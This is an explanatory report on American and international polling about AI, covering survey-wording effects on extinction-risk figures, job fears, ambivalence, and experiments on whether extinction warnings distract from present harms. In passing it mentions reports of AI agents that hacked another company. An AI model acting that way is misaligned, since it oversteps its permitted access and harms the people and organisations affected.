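Trust in government may also explain why fear of AI varies between countries. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 81% of people in Singapore trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, as did 76% in Indonesia and 73% in Malaysia. The United States came last, with 31%. People probably fear a technology less if they expect the state to control it and to help those who lose out. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in AI itself. The change in American party opinion after Trump took office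 is also consistent with this explanation.

Yet only 32% of Japanese respondents trusted their government on AI, compared with 31% in the United States. In South Korea the figure was 46%, still below the international average of 54%. Even so, people in Japan and South Korea mostly expected AI to create jobs. Levels of trust also vary between surveys. In a 2025 Pew survey, 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with the 31% who trusted their government on AI in the Ipsos survey.

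Some of the optimism may come from the samples, because online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach people who are younger, better educated and more urban than the population as a whole. In a University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, more than 80% of the employees who responded in India, China and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. But data on whole populations show that AI use is generally higher in richer countries. The survey probably reached office workers in Lagos but missed most farmers and market traders.

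The Melbourne researchers found that the differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education, but no adjustment can recover the opinions of people who never go online. Singapore is a better test because it is entirely urban and nearly everyone there has internet access. Singaporeans were still more excited than nervous about AI, and they trusted their government more than those in any other country surveyed. Unrepresentative samples may therefore exaggerate the optimism in India or Indonesia, but they are unlikely to have created all of it.

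Researchers have had little chance to test these explanations against one another. Of the 251 studies that Biały and his colleagues reviewed, only about a tenth compared several countries, and 28% covered the United States, almost three times as many as covered any other country.

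## How many people think AI could end humanity?

Most Americans think there is at least some risk that AI will end humanity. Between a quarter and a half call that outcome likely, depending on who asks and how, but very few of them rank AI among the issues that matter most to them.

The published figures range from 4% to 78%. The lowest come from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, which surveyed 2,444 American adults online in April 2023 and adjusted the answers to match the population. Yahoo and YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults in October 2025, and Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* lists the answers. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 citizens the following spring. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between May 29 and June 3.

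The highest figures come from September 2026, just after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Politico and the polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online between September 13 and 15, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University published another poll on September 30.

| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
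| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | AI is the single most likely cause of human extinction | 4% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction by AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | The same, within 50 years | 22% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will "cause the end of the human race" | 45% |
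| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Any risk at all, including a small one | 78% |

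### Likely, possible or worrying

Politico's 78% includes people who think the risk is small. According to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, 17% called the destruction of humanity almost certain, 46% saw a significant or moderate risk, 15% saw a small one, and 7% saw none. The remaining 15% or so didn't answer.

People can see a risk of extinction without thinking it likely. Sam Altman, who once put the chance at about 2%, would count towards the 78% but not towards The Argument's 27%. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years alarmed many people in September, but even he wouldn't necessarily call extinction likely in that decade. If respondents in the 27% meant "likely" literally, they may be more pessimistic than he is, but some probably meant only that extinction could well happen.

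The Argument's 27% and Yahoo's 53% both count people who called the outcome likely, so that word can't explain the gap between them. "Destroy humanity" is vaguer than "go extinct", and someone who expects AI to ruin art, friendship and democracy could agree with it while expecting everyone to survive. The Argument also polled only registered voters, who tend to be older than adults in general, and older people have been less worried about this in other polls. These differences may not account for the whole 26-point gap.

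Being concerned about extinction is different from expecting it. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people who say they are concerned may mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. In April 2023, 62% of Americans told YouGov that an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were at least somewhat concerned about it, presumably because many believers expect God to end the world one day without worrying about it.

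Quinnipiac's 73% reflects the easiest kind of concern to express, because AI can "potentially threaten" human survival without ending it. The threat could also come from people. Quinnipiac found that 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. YouGov's 45% is also lower partly because 18% of its respondents weren't sure, compared with about 2% of Quinnipiac's. Among people who gave an opinion, the figures are roughly 54% for YouGov and 74% for Quinnipiac, which shrinks the gap from 28 points to 20.

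People's answers depend heavily on the time limit in the question. Rethink Priorities found that more than twice as many people thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years as within ten. In a YouGov poll earlier the same month, which set no time limit, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity. The two polls' results may differ partly because Rethink Priorities offered the answer "slightly likely", which suits someone who thinks the chance is real but low.

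Only 4% picked AI because Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of extinction, and 42% chose nuclear war. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction from AI and a 20% chance from nuclear war has to pick nuclear war, however worried she is about AI. AI could therefore be many people's second choice, which the survey wouldn't show. When YouGov (2025) let people choose up to three causes, nuclear war still led with 55%, followed by climate change with 34% and a pandemic with 26%.

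### How YouGov tested its own question

YouGov's 2023 polls show how to look for a wording effect. In early April, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned. Critics on social media and in the press suspected that earlier questions in the poll had frightened people into that answer. Those questions had just asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and then whether respondents supported a pause in AI development, quoting an open letter about "profound risks to society and humanity".

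So YouGov designed a second poll of 1,000 citizens, dropping the question about intelligence and moving the one about a pause to the end. YouGov first asked about human extinction from any cause, then listed AI among nine possible causes and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. Only people who didn't give that answer were asked how concerned they were.

The result was again 46%. This suggests that the original figure wasn't just due to the context in which the question was asked, but YouGov had changed several things at once, and their effects may have cancelled out. For example, removing the letter might have made people less worried, while a series of questions about nuclear war and pandemics made them more worried.

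Random assignment avoids this problem, and YouGov used it in the same poll to test the question about a pause. It gave each respondent one of three versions: a bare question, the original with the letter's warning, or a version that added the critics' reply. Support was 57%, 61% and 60%. With only about 330 people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. Support for the original wording changed more between the two polls, falling from 69% to 61%. By the second poll, news about the letter had faded a little and people answered after thinking about extinction in general, so the timing or the order of the questions may have mattered more than the wording.

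The redesigned poll also produced an inconsistency. Only 43% were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, but later in the same survey 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Anyone in the second group should also be in the first. YouGov called this an example of the *conjunction fallacy*, the mistake of thinking a specific story more likely than the general one that contains it. Strictly speaking, the fallacy is about probability rather than concern, but naming a cause has a similar effect in polls about concern. It raises the figure because people find it easier to worry about a vivid threat such as nuclear war than about "the end of the human race".

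The same thing may happen with AI, but the evidence is weak. In March 2026, 41% of respondents told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. A few weeks later, 45% said they were concerned that AI would, even though AI is a technology. A four-point difference between two polls of this size could be chance.

### Agreement bias and small probabilities

*Agreement bias* is the tendency to say yes to whatever statement a pollster presents. The Yahoo survey shows signs of it: 61% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. These figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have called both likely. Some of them may have used "somewhat likely" to mean "possible", in which case they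 weren't contradicting themselves. But the 53% who said AI was likely to destroy humanity may also have meant only that it was possible.

YouGov asked Americans about nine threats that might end the human race. A quarter were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, and one in ten were concerned about all nine threats, including a worldwide inability to have children. A few may sincerely fear all of these things, but others were probably just agreeing or clicking through to finish the survey. Far more people, 46%, were concerned about AI than about aliens or about all nine threats, so most of the concern about AI can't come from people who worry about everything on the list.

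Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, is harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published it. Respondents read a description of superhuman AI, including a line that critics "warn of extreme risks", and then rated possible reasons not to build it. Two-thirds (66%) called potential human extinction a good reason, which they could do without expecting it to happen. More surprisingly, 23% called it a bad reason, and nearly as many people (61%) called changes to "human society and values" a good reason. The small gap suggests that respondents didn't weigh each danger separately.

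Careless answers can also outnumber sincere ones when few people hold a view. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people in a sample of 1,000 really think extinction within ten years is at least moderately likely. Another 50 click at random among five possible answers, three of which count as "moderately likely" or more. About 30 of them would choose one of those three, so the pollster would report 5% instead of 2%. A larger sample would not fix this. Rethink Priorities removed people who failed attention checks, which helps, but the checks don't catch everyone.

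Words such as "unlikely" can also describe both a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-million chance, which a government should treat very differently. Asking for a percentage only partly solves this problem, since people often say 50% when they mean they have no idea.

People may also play down their fear of extinction to avoid sounding unhinged, or exaggerate it to avoid sounding naive. Rethink Priorities tried to detect this by asking respondents what percentage of other Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years. The median guess was 13%, somewhat above the 9% who said they thought so themselves. Respondents may have slightly understated their own fears, or they may have misjudged what other people think.

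Ignorance about AI doesn't seem to explain the concern. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Bryson Gillette tested people on what AI could already do, and 79% of the highest scorers called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. Age probably explains some of these differences. Adults under 30, who use AI the most, were twice as likely as people aged 65 and over to be concerned about AI ending humanity (60% vs. 30%). But YouGov found an age gap of about the same size in concern about alien invasions and asteroids, so young people may just be more willing to say they are concerned about unusual disasters.

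### Before and after the September warnings

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) argued that belief in extinction "rose on cue" after the warnings of September 8 and the following days. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, also presented Politico's 63% as a new state of affairs, though nobody had asked respondents whether they were terrified. That figure is ten points higher than Yahoo's 53% from a year earlier, but the warnings may not explain the difference. Politico counted people who saw a "moderate" risk, while Yahoo counted people who called the outcome likely, and the different wording could produce the gap by itself.

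Polls can be compared fairly only if they ask identical questions. The best such questions available are about AI's effects in general rather than extinction, and the answers have changed little. A Reuters report, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20. In that poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The rise may be real, but it could also be chance, since the September poll had a margin of error of three points and two such polls can differ by about four points when opinion hasn't changed. In Quinnipiac University's polling, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March.

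In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of September 18–21, describes a different trend, as its title shows. In that poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, though the question was about AI's risks in general, not just extinction.

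Concern about extinction had also been changing before anyone resigned. YouGov has asked Americans the same question repeatedly since 2023. The share who were very or somewhat concerned fell from 46% in April of that year, soon after ChatGPT appeared, to 43% in November (YouGov, 2023) and to 36% at the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs. It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June (YouGov, 2025), and 45% in the spring of 2026. Concern had therefore recovered well before September 2026, so if a later poll shows 50%, some of the increase may only continue that recovery.

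The warnings therefore probably moved general attitudes to AI by a few points at most in their first weeks. They could have had a larger effect on belief in extinction, which was their subject, but the September figures can't isolate it. Other news could also have affected those figures, including further reports about the OpenAI agents that had hacked another company.

In Politico's poll, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe their own warnings, while 26% called the warnings marketing. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in these leaders, so people can evidently distrust them and still think their fear is sincere. Although President Trump had dismissed the danger, 60% of his voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's.

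### Few people treat it as a top issue

*Salience* is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction by AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Of all voters, 25% thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

Voters who thought AI would probably cause human extinction were hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a priority. Of every 100 voters, 27 thought extinction likely, and only about two of those 27 ranked AI as a top issue. About four of the other 73 did. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction and 5% of everyone else, a difference too small to mean much after rounding.

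Jain's title goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care". A voter may rank AI third, after the cost of living and health care. She may think extinction is likely but centuries away, or that no candidate would do anything about it. Nuclear war has worried far more Americans than AI has, and they seldom vote on that either. But some of these voters probably don't hold the belief very firmly, and gave an opinion mostly because someone asked for one.

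Other measures also suggest that the fear is widespread but not very strong. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 18% were very concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 63% about misleading deepfakes, 54% about the erosion of privacy and 45% about the replacement of jobs. The lowest figure for the 15 other harms YouGov listed was 37%, for the reinforcement of social biases. In 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. Expecting AI to do more harm than good predicted worry better than a belief in extinction did. The researchers suggested that losing a job is easier to imagine than everyone dying, and that people feel they can do more about job loss.

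The blog SmarterArticles looks for evidence in what people do, and cites a march of about 300 people through King's Cross in London in February 2026. PauseAI, one of the organisers, called it the largest protest yet about AI safety, but that is a very small crowd for a threat that majorities say they take seriously. The blog also notes that AI was not among the 16 national problems Gallup asked Americans about in March. This is weaker evidence, because people can't tell a pollster they are worried about something that isn't on the list.

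Jain expects voters to care more once they see AI's effects in their own lives. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular in the abstract, but polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022. The comparison fits job losses better than extinction, because voters can't respond to extinction after it happens. They would probably have to see a smaller disaster before extinction risk became important to them, and one of Jain's colleagues worried that it would take such a crisis.

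The alarm in September didn't make AI a leading issue in the November elections. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That leaves only about three in ten for all other issues, including immigration, health care and AI. NBC's exit polls also found voters most concerned with economics, according to *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026). Exit polls usually offer a short list of issues, which can leave out smaller concerns but would be very unlikely to leave out one that had overtaken the economy.

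Many of the same voters would still welcome slower development. In October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), and 86% had told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. However, people give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster, and a politician who ignores such a majority may not lose many votes. Data centres affect the people who live near them more directly. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that big majorities of voters opposed building them in their own community.

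## How do people hold hope and fear at the same time?

Many Americans accept parts of more than one message about AI. The Economist/YouGov poll of September 18–21, 2026, found that many people expected big benefits from AI, while concern about it was rising quickly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a poll from the same month that found both optimism about scientific advances and worry about jobs. Most respondents to that poll also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

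People can hope for some effects of AI and fear others. A woman with diabetes may hope that AI helps to find a cure and still worry that it will take her job at an insurance company. Psychologists use the term *ambivalence* for holding favourable and unfavourable views of the same thing at once. But a poll can find that hope and fear are both common in a country without showing that the same people feel both.

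### Growth without jobs

The Axios-CivicScience index, which began in October 2026, combines people's online answers about AI's effects on economic growth, jobs, society and quality of life, and about their support for AI development and new data centres. Berkowitz reported a net score of +10 for AI speeding up growth and −30.4 for AI creating jobs. Growth was the only one of the six measures with a positive score.

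A net score is the percentage of positive answers minus the percentage of negative ones. When CBS News (2026) asked in May whether AI would increase or decrease the number of American jobs, 18% said increase and 65% said decrease, a net score of −47. This leaves out the 17% who expected no effect. If 1% had said increase, 48% decrease and 51% no effect, the net score would also be −47, but the public would be much less worried.

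Two net scores also can't show how many people hold both views. Suppose that 45 people out of 100 expect AI to speed up growth and 35 don't, while 20 expect it to create jobs and 50 don't. The net scores are +10 and −30, almost the same as in the index. Anywhere from none to all of the 45 who expect growth could be among the 50 who don't expect new jobs, so the share of people who expect a jobless boom could be anything from zero to 45%.

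To count the people who are both hopeful and fearful about AI, a pollster has to compare each person's answers, but totals can still set limits if they come from the same people. In March, Quinnipiac University asked adults how excited they were about AI and, separately, how concerned they were. It found that 35% were at least somewhat excited and 80% were at least somewhat concerned. These figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults must have been both, and no more than 35% could have been.

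Fear without excitement was more common. At least 42% of adults were concerned but not excited, since 62% weren't excited and at most 20% either weren't concerned or didn't answer the question about concern. Strong feelings also tend to be negative. In an October Ipsos survey that Roser cites, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

Careless respondents can look ambivalent too, since someone who says yes to everything will say yes to both hope and fear. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for, and cited one as an example of what can go wrong: 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked people it had recruited at random, 3% agreed. Quinnipiac's figures are probably safer, because it calls random telephone numbers and its interviewers ask how excited people are, not whether they agree that they are excited.

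### Worse for the country than for me

Berkowitz described the difference between +10 and −30.4 as a gap between what people think AI will do collectively and what they think it will do to them individually. But the number of jobs in a country is a collective outcome, just as economic growth is, and a retired person can expect fewer jobs without worrying about losing one. Pollsters have to ask people about themselves to measure the gap Berkowitz described.

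People who feel both hope and fear about AI usually expect it to do less harm to themselves than to the country. YouGov (2026) noted that its past polls found a similar pattern on many other topics.

| Survey | The country | The person answering |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 70% expect fewer job opportunities | 30% of workers worry that AI may make their job obsolete |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 40% expect harm to society | 31% expect harm to themselves |
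| YouGov, March 2025 | 40% expect a negative effect on society | 28% expect a negative effect on their own life |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | 41% expect mostly or entirely negative effects on the economy | 35% expect a negative effect on themselves |

But workers have grown more worried about their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of American workers told Gallup they worried that technology would make their job obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier. The figure was 13% in 2017, according to Sputnik's summary of the Gallup results. Gallup finished its interviews on August 24, so the September warnings about extinction can't explain the rise. About as many workers (24%) worried about being laid off.

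Gallup asks about technology in general and Quinnipiac asks about AI, but their results are close. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 24% of workers were worried about their own jobs in 2023, 21% in 2025 and 30% in 2026.

The simplest explanation for the gap is that most people are right about their own jobs. Suppose AI lets a company with 100 employees cut ten jobs. All 100 can correctly predict that there will be fewer jobs, and 90 can correctly predict that they will keep theirs. If 30 of the 100 worry about losing their own jobs, the ten who will lose them could all be among those 30.

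There is some sign that people's fears match the evidence of harm from AI, which is strongest for the young. In Gallup's survey, 34% of people aged 18 to 44 feared that technology would make their job obsolete, compared with 19% of older people. The match is rough, because the Stanford payroll study found the employment shortfall among workers aged 22 to 25, a small part of Gallup's younger group.

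A poll of workers could also miss much of the damage, because most of it fell on young people whom companies never hired and who have no job to worry about losing. The staff those companies kept can be right both to feel safe in their own jobs and to expect fewer jobs in their field.

Even if workers have been right about their jobs so far, they could be wrong later. In Quinnipiac's poll, 48% of workers were not concerned at all about their own job. That lack of concern is reasonable for a 63-year-old plumber but harder to defend for a 30-year-old bookkeeper.

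**Optimism about oneself** might explain some of this confidence. The best way to test for it is to ask people the same question about themselves and about an average person, as the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) did in an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults. In that survey, 48.6% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, 34.7% for the average American, and fewer still for themselves.

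People's optimism about themselves can't explain the 14-point drop between the question about society and the one about the average American, since neither is about themselves. They may have been thinking of dangers such as faked election videos, which can damage a country without much affecting most people in it. Optimism could explain the further drop between the average American and oneself.

Even that drop doesn't prove anyone is mistaken. If 90 workers each had a 2% chance of losing their job to AI, and ten call-centre agents each had an 82% chance, the average risk would be 10%. Ninety of the 100 workers would then be right to think they were safer than average.

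The 2025 YouGov figures suggest that some people expect AI to have little effect on their own lives. Among those who didn't use AI every week, 50% expected it to harm society and 36% expected it to harm their own life. But they were also less likely to expect a benefit for themselves (13%) than for society (19%), which would be surprising if they were optimistic about their own future. Weekly users fit the optimism explanation better, since more of them expected a positive effect on their own life (62%) than on society (56%).

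**News** could also produce the gap, if people judge the risk to their own job by what they see at work and the risk to jobs nationally by what they read. In an older YouGov poll, only 13% of Americans knew anyone who had lost a job or working hours because of AI, which YouGov suggested was why few workers feared it for themselves. With so few people affected in their own circle, most Americans must have got their idea of AI's effect on jobs nationally from elsewhere.

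Two other findings support this explanation. In Quinnipiac's poll, 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers expected AI to reduce job opportunities. If people were judging by their own workplaces, one might expect white-collar workers to be more pessimistic, because their jobs tend to be more exposed to AI. YouGov also found that in the spring of 2025, the share of Americans who expected AI to harm society rose, while the share who expected it to cut jobs in their own industry fell.

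Neither finding is conclusive. Some blue-collar workers also have good reasons to worry. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on the motorway. Personal experience of job loss may also be growing. Berkowitz cites an August 2026 survey in which more than a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had.

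People who rely on the news aren't necessarily misinformed. A dentist's receptionist sees only one office, so a good report on national employment figures will teach her more about the labour market than her own job can.

Asking about households gives a higher figure than asking workers about themselves. The American Bazaar's *Over 50% Americans fear job loss over AI, new poll shows* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 53% worried that AI could put them or someone else in their household out of work. Some of the difference arises because a household can have more than one worker. If 30% of workers worry about their jobs, and the worries of two workers in a household are unrelated, then about 51% of two-earner households include at least one worried worker. But many households have one earner or none, so this can't explain all of the difference. People may also find it easier to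 imagine a husband or a daughter losing a job than losing their own.

### Ambivalence, ignorance and indifference

The 52% of Americans who told Gallup (2026) that AI does equal amounts of harm and good may include three kinds of people, only the first of whom are ambivalent. A nurse might be glad that AI can spot tumours and afraid that her hospital will use it to cut staff. Her brother might know almost nothing about AI and choose the middle answer because it seems safe. Their neighbour might know what AI does and not care.

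A "don't know" option helps to separate people who are ambivalent about AI from people who are unsure what they think. In August 2025, YouGov asked whether AI's benefits for society outweighed its drawbacks. Of those polled, 20% said the two were about equal and 19% said they didn't know. Without a "don't know" option, some of that 19% would probably have chosen "about equal", and the poll would have overstated how many people were ambivalent.

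People don't necessarily become hopeful as they make up their minds about AI. Research!America (2026), an alliance that promotes medical research, has repeatedly asked Americans to choose between a statement about AI's benefits and one about its risks. More people in every age group now choose the risks, and fewer people in most age groups say they are not sure. The exception to this pessimism is people aged 25 to 34, 57% of whom still chose the benefits in 2026. But the question is a poor way to find people who feel both hope and fear, because they have to pick one statement or say they are not sure.

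People who expect AI to do equal amounts of harm and good may expect a lot of both or very little of either. To tell these two groups apart, a pollster has to ask people to rate the harm and the good in separate questions.

| | Sees large risks | Sees small risks |
|---|---|---|
| **Sees large benefits** | Ambivalent | Hopeful |
| **Sees small benefits** | Fearful | Indifferent |

Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* asked people to rate AI's risks and benefits for society separately. A majority rated the risks as high, and fewer rated the benefits as high. Pew also let people explain their views in their own words, which is a useful check because someone who can give reasons for both hope and fear is probably not choosing answers carelessly.

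Quinnipiac's two questions also imply that at most 18% of adults were neither excited nor concerned about AI, since only 18% were unconcerned and some of them may have been excited. But people can say they are concerned and then never think about AI again. Rankings of the issues that matter most to voters measure that kind of indifference better, and AI ranks low in them.

Quinnipiac also asked people how much they knew about AI, and those who said they knew a lot were more likely to be ambivalent.

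| Says they know about AI | Excited | Concerned | Share who must be both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 44% | 79% | 23% to 44% |
| A good amount | 44% | 83% | 27% to 44% |
| Just some | 37% | 83% | 20% to 37% |
| Hardly anything | 12% | 70% | 0% to 12% |

The lowest possible figure for mixed feelings among people who say they know a great deal about AI is nearly twice the highest possible figure among those who say they know hardly anything. So ignorance is a poor explanation for mixed feelings if people judge their own knowledge reasonably well, though they often don't.

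Some people who seem ambivalent about AI like it for certain tasks and dislike it for others. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* found Americans fairly comfortable with AI doing impersonal or boring work such as proofreading. They were less comfortable with it diagnosing illness, doing their taxes or driving their taxi. Someone with all of these views may not be ambivalent about any single use.

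Other people want AI and a safeguard against it in the same task. Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted both the AI and a human, while 14% would rely on the human alone and 3% on the AI alone.

### What people want done

The September CBS poll found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. People who see both large benefits and large risks might well prefer this, but so might people who are simply afraid and think AI development can't be stopped.

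Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before the September warnings. In May, 71% said so, while 2% said it was moving too slowly (YouGov, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said "too fast" and 8% "too slowly" in a late September survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The two polls used different samples, so the lower figure doesn't show that people had become less worried, but it also gives no sign that the warnings made them more eager for a slowdown. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said AI was moving too fast.

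In the same survey, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also wanted the government to prioritise economic growth and limit environmental harm. About half rated promoting innovation as extremely or very important, and slightly fewer said the same about competing with China.

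People can call everything on a list important, so these answers don't show what they would give up. In a *Fox News Poll* that offered a harder choice, eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI that manages its risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China (Balara, 2025). Most voters chose caution even when the question mentioned a possible drawback, although "careful" is a more appealing word than "slow". By May 2026, 77% of voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to deal with AI regulation (Balara, 2026, in *Fox News Poll*).

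People who want to protect workers may disagree about how to do it. A government could pay companies to keep staff, guarantee a job to anyone who wants one, or send everyone a basic income. For someone who expects AI to bring growth without jobs, a guaranteed job would provide work as well as money, while a basic income would provide a share of the growth even if there were no useful work for her to do.

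Many Americans doubt that politicians will do what they want on AI. In March, 74% told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In the Associated Press survey, 31% approved of how President Trump was handling the issue. When Labow's colleagues asked which party would do a better job, 23% said the Democrats and 21% said the Republicans, but 39% trusted neither.

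## Do warnings and promises change what people think?

Warnings and promises change what people think at least a little in the minutes after they read them. Polls can't show this well, because answers changed by only a few points after the September 2026 warnings, and other news could have caused that. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, so a clear difference between the groups afterwards probably comes from the messages. Most such experiments show that warnings can make people more worried but do much less to change which policies they want.

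### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings often say they draw attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, faked images and lost jobs. Lennard made this argument about technology bosses. *Big bang, low bar* reports that in 2023 the editors of the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

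Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. They randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, either about AI as a threat to humanity, about its present harms or about its benefits. The fourth read none. Everyone then rated how far AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

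The extinction headlines made people take extinction more seriously. In the first experiment, they raised the average rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale, about the same as if 28 readers in 100 had moved up a point and nobody else had moved. In the third experiment, the rise was 0.25. Concern about present harms didn't fall, and in the first experiment it rose by 0.18. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

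One exception came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance, and with that many tests, about three would look significant by chance if the headlines had no effect. After they adjusted for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The third and largest experiment found no such drop, so a large distraction effect is unlikely, though a small one is still possible.

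*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* went further and concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That is too strong, because the experiments tested only individual readers. A reader can rate both dangers highly in a survey, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. If legislators spent all their time on superintelligence, they would have none for faked images, however worried they were about both.

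To find out whether extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms, researchers would have to count articles, hearings and bills about those harms before and after a wave of warnings. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that talk about the distant future doesn't automatically make people less alert to today's problems.

### A book talk at Harvard

In March 2026 about 180 people attended an hour-long event at Harvard on the argument that AI will kill everyone, far longer than the minute or two it takes to read five headlines. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then had a longer conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, who raised objections, including that AI systems trained on human writing might be better able to understand human values.

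*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers 89 people gave to the same anonymous survey before and after the event. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved up by only one, from about 50% to about 70%. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer.

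Newcomers to the subject changed their minds most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it, but two people are far too few to show how experts in general would react.

The audience had chosen to attend and was unusually worried before Soares spoke. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. People who spend an evening at a talk with that title may also be unusually open to its argument, so the same talk might have less effect on a random group of voters. It might have more effect if most of those voters were new to the subject.

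The survey also had no control group, so it can't show how much of the change came from the talk. Some people might have changed their answer after simply thinking about the question for an hour, and others may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Kestin and Soares could have dealt with the first problem by sending a random half of the audience to a talk on another subject, though few people would have accepted that. It also matters that Soares both gave the talk and helped write the study, although he and Kestin are open about its limits.

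### Does it matter if people say that AI "thinks"?

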